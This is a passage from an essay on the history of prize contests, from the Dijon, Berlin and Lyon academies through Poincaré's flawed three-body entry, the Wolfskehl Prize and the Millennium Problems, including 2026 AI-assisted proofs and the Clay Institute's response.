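In January 1840 the Society refused him the prize and published a short statement of its reasons. The judges held that he had misunderstood the question. They considered the connection between ethics and metaphysics the main subject, but he had tried to set up a principle of ethics and had left that connection to, in effect, an appendix. They also thought he had failed to show that compassion was a sufficient foundation for ethics, and they objected that he had mentioned several distinguished recent philosophers indecently.

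Schopenhauer published both essays in 1841, stating on the title page that the Danish Society had not crowned the second. Like Harrison with the Longitude Act, he appealed to the published terms, arguing that the question had asked for the foundation of morality and he had given one. He had a fair case on the wording. The Society's objection to his proof was reasonable, and critics still press it, since it is not obvious why fairness to people we do not pity should depend on pity. Its complaint about his manners, which had no bearing on the question, mainly concerned his abuse of Fichte and Hegel, and he used much of his preface to attack Hegel again.

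### What the questions set in motion

Rousseau left unusually strong testimony about the effect of a contest on an entrant. In October 1749, while walking to Vincennes, outside Paris, to visit his friend Denis Diderot in prison, he read the Dijon question in a newspaper. In a letter of 1762 he described being dazzled by a crowd of ideas, sitting under a tree for half an hour, and finding afterwards that he had wept on his waistcoat without noticing. He traced both *Discourses* and *Emile*, his book on education, to that half hour.

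Diderot remembered it differently. He said that Rousseau asked him which side to take, and that he replied Rousseau would take the side nobody else would. Some of Diderot's friends even claimed that Rousseau had meant to answer yes until Diderot talked him out of it. Rousseau wrote his account more than a decade later, when he had quarrelled with Diderot and had reasons to present his philosophy as a revelation. In both versions, the prize question prompted the essay. The years of controversy that followed also pushed Rousseau to work out a better theory than the one that had won.

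The contest's effect on Kant is harder to isolate, because he wrote other essays on philosophical method at about the same time. It did give him a reason to organize his contrast between philosophy and mathematics. He referred students to the essay in 1765, and the *Critique* of 1781 keeps the essay's claim that philosophers cannot use definitions as geometers do, though on a new theoretical basis. The essay also separates what a person must do to reach some end from what a person must do regardless, a distinction that became central to his ethics. Kant later wrote a reply to another Berlin question, on the progress of metaphysics, but apparently never submitted it.

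Schopenhauer had already published the core of his ethics in 1818. Because entries had to be anonymous, he could not refer to his own books and had to argue from facts that any reader would grant. This unplanned effect of the rule made his two essays easier to follow than his main work. Becker changed least of all. He spent much of his career educating ordinary people, and his advice book for peasants became one of the best-selling German books of its time.

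A contest could also start a debate without finding a winner. In 1780 the writer Guillaume-Thomas Raynal gave the Lyon academy 1,200 livres for the best essay on whether the discovery of America had been useful or harmful to mankind, and on how to remedy the harm. The academy ran the contest four times by 1789, received 50 essays and crowned none. One judge's notes include "feebly thought, feebly written". Few entrants had much to propose on remedies, the hardest part of the question. But people who never entered also published answers, in Boston and Copenhagen among other places, one as late as 1795. Van Ruymbeke and Toti conclude that academies were seldom the source of new thinking but gave it a larger audience.

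### Did the committees recognise the essays that lasted?

The academies sometimes recognized lasting work. Dijon crowned Rousseau's first *Discourse*, and Berlin placed Kant a close second. In 1771 Berlin also gave its prize to Johann Gottfried Herder for an essay on the origin of language, which philosophers and linguists still read. *Notes to Information* (Adriaans, 2023) dates the question to 1769. Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* and Schopenhauer's essay on morality did not win. In both cases the essay did not fit a rule or the judges' reading of the question, and at least one of the authors had knowingly taken that risk.

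We remember these cases because of who entered, so they cannot provide a success rate. Well-known Enlightenment authors made up less than 15 per cent of competitors in the French contests. Kant in the Classroom lists 45 Berlin questions, of which 38 produced a winning essay, and few readers today could name more than two or three of the winners. Caradonna's study does not provide a success rate either, since it is mostly about the practice of competing, and Vardi criticises it for neglecting the essays' content.

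The losing essays would show how often a committee overlooked something good, but many of them are lost. Only 13 of Lyon's 50 survive. Even where a manuscript remains in an archive, the jury may have burned the envelope with the author's name.

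## King Oscar II's mathematics prize and Poincaré's mistaken entry

In January 1889 King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway awarded a mathematics prize to Henri Poincaré, a 34-year-old professor in Paris, for an essay that did not solve the problem the judges had set. Ten months later, when the essay was already in print, Poincaré found that one of its main results was false. While correcting the error, he discovered what mathematicians now call chaos. Another mathematician solved the original problem for three bodies in 1912, but hardly anyone has found a use for the solution.

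### The competition and its judges

The organiser was Gösta Mittag-Leffler, professor of mathematics in Stockholm and founder of the journal *Acta Mathematica*, which the king had helped to finance. Barrow-Green (1993), in *Poincare and the Three Body Problem*, reconstructs the contest from Mittag-Leffler's letters. In 1884 Mittag-Leffler planned to have five judges from different countries and a new contest every four years at most. The mathematician Sofia Kovalevskaya warned him that such eminent men would never agree by post, and that each would be outraged at the choice of the others. He settled for a single contest, judged by himself and two of his former teachers, Karl Weierstrass in Berlin and Charles Hermite in Paris.

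Mittag-Leffler wanted the contest to set questions. He wrote that judges who had to pick the best mathematics of the past four years would fall back on national ideas of what mattered, but would have to be more objective if they were judging answers to a specific question. Hermite thought a single question would exclude too many good mathematicians, and the judges feared a completely open contest would leave them with several equally good entries on unrelated subjects. They compromised by setting four questions and also letting entrants choose another topic.

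Acta Mathematica published the announcement in 1885. The winner would receive 2,500 crowns, about a third of Mittag-Leffler's annual salary, and a gold medal worth 1,000 francs (roughly 700 crowns). Entries were due by 1 June 1888 and had to bear a motto and come with a sealed envelope, as in the academies' essay contests.

Weierstrass proposed three of the questions and Hermite proposed the fourth, about a class of functions Poincaré had introduced. Hermite later admitted he had set it with Poincaré in mind.

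Leopold Kronecker, Weierstrass's colleague and rival in Berlin, was furious that nobody had asked him to be a judge. He accused Mittag-Leffler of using the contest to advertise the journal. He also said that he was the best person to judge Hermite's question and that he had already proved that the required results were impossible. Mittag-Leffler replied with flattery, saying he had preferred Weierstrass only because Weierstrass was older.

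### What the first question asked

Newton's law of gravity gives the force of attraction between any two bodies. For two bodies, such as the sun and one planet, a mathematician can work out the paths exactly. With three or more, every body disturbs all the others, and nobody had found a general solution. The first question was to find a solution for any number of bodies, treated as points that never collide.

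The solution had to give the position of each body at any time as an infinite series. Each term would be a known function of time, and adding terms would bring the sum closer to the true position. The series also had to converge uniformly, so that for any desired accuracy, some fixed number of terms would be enough over the whole period. Weierstrass meant any finite period, however long, although some readers thought he wanted uniform convergence over infinite time.

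Weierstrass hoped that such a formula would show whether the solar system is stable or a planet might eventually drift away. He had tried the problem and found a series, but he could not prove that it converged. He was optimistic because the mathematician Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet, who died in 1859, had reportedly told Kronecker that he had a method for such problems and had used it to prove the solar system stable. The announcement repeated this story. In 1888 Kronecker complained to the Berlin Academy that Weierstrass had got it wrong, since Dirichlet had mentioned the proof and the method on separate occasions. The judges put off replying, and Kronecker died in 1891.

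This criterion was fairly strict, since mathematicians can check whether a series satisfies the equations and converges. The rest of the announcement was looser. The prize was for the "best memoir" on one of the four subjects, and if nobody solved the *n*-body problem, the judges could reward a complete solution to another problem in mechanics.

### The twelve entries

Of the twelve entries, five attempted the first question, one attempted the third, and six were on topics the entrants chose themselves. However, in the unfinished report that Mittag-Leffler later published, Weierstrass wrote that only the first question had attracted anyone.

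Historians have identified only four of the authors, all French. They were Poincaré; Paul Appell, a professor at the Sorbonne; Guy de Longchamps, a professor in Paris who complained to Hermite when he did not win; and Jean Escary, who taught at a military school. After losing, Escary wrote to praise Poincaré and to send corrections to his own paper. Cyrus Legg of Clapham in London submitted a thirteenth entry too late. He claimed to have trisected the angle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

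The contest therefore reached a few people outside the judges' circle, but both men it honoured were former students of Hermite and regular contributors to Acta Mathematica. Anonymity made little difference, because Poincaré had told Mittag-Leffler in 1887 that he meant to enter, and he sent a signed letter with his essay instead of a sealed envelope. Mittag-Leffler later asked him for the envelope.

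### Why Poincaré won

Poincaré studied a simplified case rather than trying to find the formula for *n* bodies. In this case, now called the restricted three-body problem, two heavy bodies circle each other and a third, too light to affect them, moves in the same plane. His example was a small planet pulled by the sun and Jupiter.

Even in this case, Poincaré mostly asked what kinds of motion were possible and did not try to calculate positions. Four numbers describe the light body at any moment, two for its position and two for its velocity. One combination of the four never changes, so three are enough, and a point in three-dimensional space can represent the body's state. As the body moves, this point traces a curve. Poincaré placed a surface across the curve and studied only the points where the curve crossed it, one dot for each circuit. A periodic orbit, which repeats exactly, can then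 appear as a single dot.

The essay proved that under certain conditions the system returns again and again to nearly the same state. It also showed that the series astronomers were using for such problems do not converge in general, and that the restricted problem has no further conserved quantity of a certain kind, which would have made it much easier to solve. Weierstrass thought these two negative results were the most important, because they showed that a solution would need an entirely new approach.

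Within a fortnight of the deadline, Mittag-Leffler thought only three entries worth considering, and by the autumn the judges had agreed that Poincaré should win. Appell, who had written on a topic of his own, received an honourable mention and a medal. Rågstedt quotes Weierstrass's advice in *From Order to Chaos* to tell the king that Poincaré's work was not a complete solution but would "inaugurate a new era in the history of celestial mechanics". A prize for proving one stated theorem, such as the Wolfskehl Prize, would have paid Poincaré nothing for an incomplete solution.

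The judges recognised the essay's quality long before they understood it. Hermite complained that Poincaré left large gaps in his arguments and, when asked to fill them, would say only that it was so. Mittag-Leffler ignored the anonymity rule and wrote to Poincaré for explanations. He received nine notes, which added 93 pages and lengthened the essay by more than half. Weierstrass disapproved because in Germany a prize essay was supposed to appear exactly as submitted. Hermite did not want to write the official report, because he would have had to rely on Poincaré's explanations and would no longer be acting as a judge.

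### The error

In July 1889 Edvard Phragmén, a former student of Mittag-Leffler's who was preparing Poincaré's essay for print, found some passages obscure. He wanted to know how Poincaré could be sure that certain series converged. Poincaré sent two more explanatory notes, but Phragmén was not satisfied and wrote again in the autumn. While working on the answers, Poincaré discovered a serious mistake in a different part of the essay. On 30 November he telegraphed Mittag-Leffler to stop the presses.

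The mistake concerned orbits near an unstable periodic orbit. On Poincaré's surface, the periodic orbit is a fixed dot. Most states near the dot eventually move away, but some get closer to it with each circuit. These lie on a curve that leads into the dot and is now called the stable curve. Other states approach the dot if one runs time backwards, and they lie on the unstable curve, which leads out of it. Poincaré had argued that the unstable curve bends round and joins the stable curve perfectly, making a closed loop. In the full three-dimensional space, this loop would be part of a closed surface that no orbit can cross. His claim of stability was that a system starting inside this surface would stay inside for ever.

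Poincaré had shown only that the two curves come extremely close to joining. He then relied on a result he thought he had proved, that a curve of this kind must close exactly if it nearly closes. He had missed the possibility that the curves cross.

Poincaré had missed the gap because he relied on the series that worried Phragmén. These described the curves in powers of μ, the mass of the smaller of the two heavy bodies, and he believed that they converged. Their first terms give an excellent approximation, but the sum does not approach a limit as more terms are added. The gap between the curves is also smaller than any power of μ, so it does not appear in any term. The quantity *e*^(−1/√μ) is small in the same way. When μ is 0.0001, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is smaller than μ¹⁰ but not zero.

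Poincaré wrote to Mittag-Leffler, "It is not true that the asymptotic surfaces are closed," referring to the surfaces that these curves belong to. He asked whether the remaining results still deserved the prize. Mittag-Leffler decided to stand by him and keep the error quiet. Copies had already gone to Hermite, Weierstrass and several other mathematicians and astronomers, though luckily not to Kronecker. Mittag-Leffler recalled them without giving the real reason and had the edition destroyed. Only two copies are known to survive, both at the Mittag-Leffler Institute in Stockholm.

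He also asked Poincaré to pay for the wasted printing, which cost just over 3,500 crowns. That was about 1,000 more than the cash prize, so Poincaré lost money overall, even counting the gold medal.

Mittag-Leffler told Hermite what had happened but let Weierstrass think minor corrections had caused the delay. Weierstrass learned otherwise in February 1890, when visitors brought rumours to Berlin. He never finished his report on the essay. The revised version came out at the end of 1890, with an introduction that thanked Phragmén for helping to uncover an important error but did not explain what it was.

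Three leading mathematicians had approved a false theorem, and nobody noticed until about eighteen months after the paper was submitted. Somebody then read it closely enough to find the error because the text had to be prepared for print.

### What the corrected paper contains

In the corrected paper, the stable and unstable curves cross. Poincaré proved this for the restricted problem. The motion preserves a measure of area on his surface, and he used this to rule out the other ways the curves could lie.

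If the stable and unstable curves cross at a point X, then X lies on both, so each later circuit brings the system to another point on both curves. Each of these points is another crossing, and because they lie on the stable curve, they crowd towards the fixed dot. A single crossing therefore implies infinitely many. The same happens if time runs backwards. Poincaré later named such crossings homoclinic points.

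Between crossings, the two curves enclose small patches. The motion carries each patch to another of the same area nearer the dot, where the crossings are closer together, so the patch becomes longer and thinner. Neither curve can cross itself, so each folds back and forth more and more tightly. Two states that start very close together can lie on different sides of a fold and later end up far apart. The laws of motion still determine everything, but a tiny error in measuring the starting state can ruin a long-range forecast. Poincaré made this point in a later book, *Science and Method*, which *Poincaré Work on Celestial Mechanics* (2022) quotes.

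Barrow-Green calls the passage on these crossings arguably the first mathematical description of chaotic motion. She compared the published text with a copy of the first printing that Poincaré had corrected by hand, and found that he discovered the crossings only by repairing the error. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) gives Phragmén part of the credit. That seems fair, although he had been asking about the series and did not find the crossings himself.

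Poincaré drew no picture of his discovery and left it out of the results he highlighted in his introduction, perhaps because Mittag-Leffler had asked him not to discuss the error. Few of his contemporaries pursued it. They had no computers to trace such orbits, and most expected the solar system to move in a regular, predictable way. The American mathematician George Birkhoff took up Poincaré's methods about twenty years later, but chaos became a widely studied subject only after Edward Lorenz's work in 1963.

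### The literal solution

Karl Sundman, an astronomer in Helsinki, solved the first question for three bodies in papers he brought together in 1912. He first showed that, with a change of variables, the motion can be continued mathematically through a collision of two bodies. All three can collide only if the system's total angular momentum is zero, and he excluded that case. He then replaced time with a new variable that runs from −1 to 1 as time runs from the infinite past to the infinite future. The positions can be written as series in this variable that converge for all time, which was more than Weierstrass had asked for.

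Squeezing all of time into so short an interval puts the distant future very close to 1, where the series converge extremely slowly. Astronomers got better numbers from the old series, even though those did not converge. Sundman's series also did not show what the orbits look like or whether they are stable. Birkhoff called the work one of the most remarkable contributions to the problem but thought the series were "valueless" for calculation. The French Academy gave Sundman a prize and doubled the money, but mathematicians then largely forgot the result for decades. In 1991 Qiudong Wang extended it to *n* bodies, with series that also converge extremely slowly.

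Sundman had met the criterion for three bodies, but Weierstrass had wanted the series mainly for what it might show about the solar system. In Barrow-Green's view, the work of Andrei Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser in the 1950s and 1960s better fulfilled Weierstrass's hopes. They proved that if the disturbances are small enough, most orbits in a broad class of systems stay regular for ever and can be described by convergent series. In systems as simple as the restricted three-body problem, these regular orbits also confine the chaotic ones between them. A weaker form of the stability that Poincaré had claimed in 1888 is therefore true.

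### How much the prize caused

Poincaré would almost certainly have worked on the three-body problem without the prize. In 1881, four years before the prize was announced, he had named the problem as a motive for his new methods. By 1886 he had published on periodic orbits, on the astronomers' series and on following a curve through the points where it crosses a surface. His prize essay drew on all of this work. He continued to work on the subject afterward, publishing a three-volume treatise on celestial mechanics between 1892 and 1899 and returning to periodic orbits shortly before he died in 1912.

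The contest did give Poincaré a reason to bring these ideas together by a fixed date, and it made him explain them. He included full proofs of his two negative results, which soon became some of the best-known parts of the paper, only because Mittag-Leffler kept asking for details. The deadline may also have done some harm, since Barrow-Green suggests that haste could help explain the mistake.

It is harder to say whether Poincaré would have discovered the crossings without the prize. He often published in Acta Mathematica, so Phragmén might have questioned an ordinary article just as closely. But because the king's name was attached and the result was already public, neither Poincaré nor Mittag-Leffler could quietly drop the paper. Poincaré rewrote it in about five weeks. Without that pressure, he might have found the crossings several years later or left them to someone else. The prize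 probably had less effect on Appell, who had chosen his own essay topic.

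## Prizes for proving one stated theorem: Wolfskehl and the Millennium Problems

The Paris Academy of Sciences offered a gold medal worth 3,000 francs for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat had written in the margin of a book in the 1630s that he had a proof, but nobody ever found it. The Academy extended the deadline, still received no proof, and withdrew the question. In 1857 it awarded the medal to Ernst Kummer, a German mathematician who had neither proved the theorem nor entered the contest, for his research on complex numbers.

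### Kummer's ideal numbers

Mathematicians had hoped to prove the theorem by factorising. For an odd prime exponent *p*, the sum *x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ splits into *p* factors if one allows complex numbers whose *p*th power is 1. In March 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced to the Academy a proof that worked this way. He assumed that numbers in this larger system break down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. Joseph Liouville questioned the assumption at the same meeting. In May he read out a letter from Kummer, who had already published a proof that the assumption fails for some exponents.

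Unique factorisation fails in a simpler system, the numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5 where *a* and *b* are integers. There, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Kummer restored unique factorisation by adding what he called ideal numbers. With them he proved Fermat's Last Theorem for a large class of prime exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

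Kummer regarded Fermat's theorem as a curiosity and cared more about the reciprocity laws, another part of number theory. His ideal numbers became one of the foundations of modern algebra. The Academy could reward this work only by ignoring its own success criterion. It in effect turned an inducement prize into a recognition prize, and it probably got more than it had asked for.

### The Wolfskehl Prize

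Paul Wolfskehl came from a banking family in Darmstadt and trained as a physician. He turned to mathematics after developing multiple sclerosis, and attended Kummer's lectures in Berlin. When he died in 1906, he left 100,000 marks, often valued at more than £1 million in 1990s money, for the first person to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced the prize in June 1908 and set a closing date in September 2007.

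The Society would consider only work already in print and refused manuscripts written just for the prize, though people sent them anyway. It would wait at least two years after publication before awarding the prize, so that mathematicians in Germany and abroad had time to find mistakes. It could divide the money if several people had contributed.

The usual figure for the first year is 621 attempted proofs, or about twelve a week. It comes from a letter published by the number theorist Paulo Ribenboim, who received it in the 1970s from F. Schlichting, an assistant at Göttingen who was answering the mail. Schlichting took the number from the Society's files. Nobody had counted the attempts made after the first year, but the correspondence filled about three metres of shelving, and three or four letters still needed an answer every month. The secretary returned obvious nonsense at once and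 passed anything that looked like mathematics to an assistant. Most of these attempts used only school mathematics but were still hard to follow. Edmund Landau, a professor at Göttingen, had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave his students the manuscripts to check and the cards to fill in.

Williams's point that a criterion fixed in advance caused little trouble here holds for choosing the winner, since Göttingen never had a dispute like the one over Harrison's watch. But the clear criterion and large sum also encouraged people who could understand the question but could not tell whether they had answered it. An amateur can write a false proof in a few evenings, and someone with training then has to find the error. The Longitude Commissioners had a similar problem with hopeless schemes, though few of those took as long to refute.

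The Society spent the fund's interest on visiting lecturers, including Henri Poincaré in 1909 and Niels Bohr in 1922. Göttingen was one of the world's centres of mathematics and physics, and these visits may have done more for research than the prize did.

### How Andrew Wiles proved the theorem

The proof finally came out of research on elliptic curves, curves with equations of the form *y*² = a cubic expression in *x*. In the 1950s the mathematicians Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura, who were not working on Fermat's theorem, began to develop the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function.

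In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey noticed that if *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ were a counterexample to Fermat's theorem, the elliptic curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ) would be so strange that it should not correspond to any modular form. Ken Ribet proved this in 1986, building on work by Jean-Pierre Serre. Anyone who proved the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, even just for the family of curves that contains Frey's, would therefore have proved Fermat's theorem too.

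Andrew Wiles had wanted to prove the theorem since he read about it in a library book at age ten. His doctoral supervisor had steered him towards elliptic curves because Fermat's problem seemed to lead nowhere. After Ribet's result he worked on the conjecture for seven years, mostly in secret. He announced a proof in June 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a serious gap, as Phragmén's questions had led Poincaré to find his error. Wiles closed the gap in September 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor and published the proof in 1995. The Göttingen academy paid him in June 1997, just over two years after publication. Inflation and currency reform had reduced the fund to about 75,000 Deutschmarks, then worth roughly $50,000.

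The Wolfskehl Prize had almost nothing to do with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Taniyama, Shimura and Ribet were pursuing questions of their own, and Wiles would have worked on the problem for free. At most, the prize helped keep the problem famous enough to appear in the library book where Wiles found it at age ten.

### The seven Millennium Problems

Wiles went on to help choose the next set of prize problems as an adviser to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which the financier Landon Clay and the mathematician Arthur Jaffe had founded in 1998. At a meeting in Paris in 2000, the institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems: the Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem, P versus NP, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem. Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles later edited a volume containing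 the official description of each problem, the rules and an essay by the historian Jeremy Gray on earlier prize problems.

Most of the seven Millennium Problems require a proof or disproof of a precise statement. The Yang–Mills problem is the closest to a conceptual problem, because the solver must first construct a rigorous version of a theory that physicists already use and then prove something about it.

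Jaffe took the idea from David Hilbert, who presented 23 problems in 1900 and offered no money for solving them. Jaffe told Harvard Magazine that the money was secondary, because whoever solves one of the problems will "become immortal". If that is right, the $1 million was mainly useful for getting the public's attention.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the current rules, which date from September 2018 and closely resemble Wolfskehl's. A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must have won "general acceptance in the global mathematics community", which the institute judges from evidence such as articles, conferences and awards. If the institute decides to go further, it appoints a committee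 of at least three people, two of them specialists, to examine the solution.

The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept direct submissions for the Millennium Prizes, which spares it the kind of mail that Göttingen received. It expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable". People still send their proofs elsewhere. When the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah said in 2018 that he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blogger John D. Cook wrote about it, and his post *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function* mentions that many readers sent in simple proofs of their own within days.

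Theorem prizes normally pay nothing to someone who shows that the sponsor asked the wrong question. The institute partly remedies this by allowing a small separate award for whoever finds a counterexample that shows only that a problem needs restating.

When judging a solution, the institute must give "special attention" to whether the solver depended crucially on earlier published insights. It may name the earlier work in the citation or give its author part of the award. If it cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may award no prize.

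A solver could enforce very little in court. The institute can change or interpret the rules as it sees fit, gives no reasons for its decisions and keeps its deliberations private for fifty years. Maurer and Scotchmer would expect entrants to distrust such an offer. Distrust matters less when the people most likely to succeed aren't working for the money and the institute has a reputation to protect.

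### Perelman's refusal

The institute has offered the prize once, for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space with no edge can shrink to a point, the space is a sphere, apart from stretching and bending. This sphere is the three-dimensional counterpart of a ball's surface. In 1982 the American mathematician Richard Hamilton introduced an equation called the Ricci flow, which smooths out a space's curvature much as heat spreads evenly through a metal bar. He hoped to use it to turn any such space gradually into a perfect sphere. But the flow can pinch a space into thin necks where the curvature becomes infinite, and he could not rule out every way this might go wrong.

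Grigori Perelman, working in St Petersburg, showed how to control the necks, cut them and restart the flow. He posted three papers online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Other mathematicians spent about three years writing out the details, and their refereed accounts had to substitute for a journal publication by Perelman. The institute awarded him the prize in March 2010.

He refused it that July, having already turned down the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had left out Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. Brilliant's *Millennium Prize Problems* says he thought his own contribution was no more significant than Hamilton's.

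The institute could have included Hamilton in the prize, since the rules in force in 2010 also let it reward earlier work. It followed the usual convention in mathematics, which credits a theorem to whoever completes the proof. That convention is easy to apply, but it undervalues people like Hamilton and Kummer, who find the method but don't finish the proof. Perelman's refusal is good evidence that the prize did not motivate him, and he had been thinking about Hamilton's programme since the 1990s, before the prize existed. The institute used the money he declined to fund a temporary post in Paris for promising young mathematicians.

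### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A mathematician can win the Clay prize by proving either that a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or that it can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as speed, becomes infinite in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved blow-up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, using a model OpenAI had not released, and how the company had the proof checked by computer. The agents took 88 hours. Daily Baltic reports an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity. At that cost, even a team certain of winning the $1 million prize would have lost at least $9 million.

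The agents' method goes back to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Howlett explains in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that the equations in the official problem include a term for an outside force acting on the fluid. Most specialists leave this term out because they assume it doesn't affect whether blow-up occurs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that they might be able to cause blow-up by choosing the force cleverly. The exact wording of the prize problem therefore mattered a lot, as it had for Harrison.

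Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had taken up this approach about a year earlier. He worked with Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and they used Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their method before they could publish, and that researchers there then used their own model to finish the work. OpenAI denies this.

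The company also announced, "We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result." The mathematical blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) was unimpressed, pointing out that senior mathematicians usually leave a problem alone when they hear that somebody's doctoral student is working on it, whereas OpenAI heard that others might be close to a solution and put all its efforts into reaching one. The announcement means little in any case, because nobody can claim a Millennium Prize. The institute decides whom to honour, and the winner can only accept or, like Perelman, refuse.

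A few days later theHigherGeometer imagined that the institute, unable to give the prize to an AI, would use its clause on earlier work to give it to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The clause would allow them a share, but giving them the whole prize would be harder to justify, because the institute may add the author of earlier work to an award but has no explicit power to replace the solver. The rules refer throughout to persons, and whoever wrote them had evidently not considered that a solver might not be a person. Mathematicians have already had to improvise ways of crediting an AI. An August 2026 paper on the Riemann zeta function names Claude (2026), Anthropic's AI model, as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. One person posed the problem and guided the work, and two others, including Alpöge, took responsibility for communicating the result.

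### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. If they all lie on the line, a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x* · log *x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error there is at most about 1.1 million.

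The million dollars had not persuaded many people to try, as Scientific American noted in the title of its article *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. A prize can't do much to get a problem solved if nobody knows where to start.

Alpöge found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude and announced it in a four-page note. Maier (2026) emphasises in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper accompanied it. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean has to spell out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to follow the argument, but somebody still has to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one.

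The volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several separately written programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved incapable of accepting a false one.

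Sutherland (2026) logged many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* within hours of the announcement. One of the independent programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used several AI models to write a guide in ordinary mathematical language. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the second draft, which is 265 pages long. The draft reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further statements that it does not prove. These gaps do not put the result in doubt, because the Lean code contains a complete proof. But after two days' work with AI help, Rubinstein still had no complete account that a person could read.

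### Correctness and understanding

The Clay Mathematics Institute first responded to these events on 11 September. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's own process "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute granted that its rules came from a time when computer checking was much less developed, but maintained that the principles behind them, which concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold.

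The institute has not decided whether to award either prize. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing. Unless the institute changes the rules, it cannot pay for the Riemann proof before late 2028, and the two-year wait will not start until it recognises the proof as published.

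The institute has a good argument for its position. It chose the seven problems because it expected their solutions to require new ideas that would be useful far beyond the problems themselves. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has few applications of its own, but mathematicians have used Kummer's ideal numbers and Wiles's methods ever since. If nobody can extract the ideas from 17 million lines of code, mathematicians will have gained little beyond the fact itself. Sundman's solution of the three-body problem was also correct, but hardly anyone used it for decades.

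The clause on earlier work gives the institute a more practical reason to wait. The institute can't tell whether a proof depends crucially on somebody's published insight until people understand the proof's main insights. For Navier–Stokes, people have a fair idea of what those are but still disagree about who deserves the credit.

One can argue, on the other side, that acceptance was always a way to check whether a proof was correct. Göttingen introduced its two-year wait to give mathematicians time to look for errors, and the institute's rule requires a proof to survive "rigorous examination" for two years. Lean checks proofs better than people do. Hermite, Weierstrass and Mittag-Leffler approved a false theorem, and Wiles presented a proof with a gap to a room of experts. The Lean community has "full confidence" in the Riemann proof. A sponsor that now also asks for understanding looks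 rather like the Board of Longitude, which, after Harrison's watch had passed its test, asked him to explain it and get other people to copy it.

Understanding is also a much looser criterion than proof. Only a few specialists followed every step of Wiles's argument, and the institute has not specified how many people must understand a proof, or how well. If others do most of the explaining, it is unclear why the prize should depend on their success. Perelman's proof also needed years of work by others, but they were checking whether it was right.

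The comparison with Harrison is limited, because the published rules have always required general acceptance, and the institute looks for evidence such as articles and conferences, which consist mostly of people discussing a solution. Alpöge could not claim to be surprised by this. The institute therefore has good reason to take its time, particularly over credit. It would have a weaker case for refusing the prize altogether if specialists agreed that the theorem was true and knew whose ideas had gone into the proof, but found the argument too long to enjoy, because its problem descriptions don't require a proof to be short or illuminating.

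### Paying people to evaluate proofs

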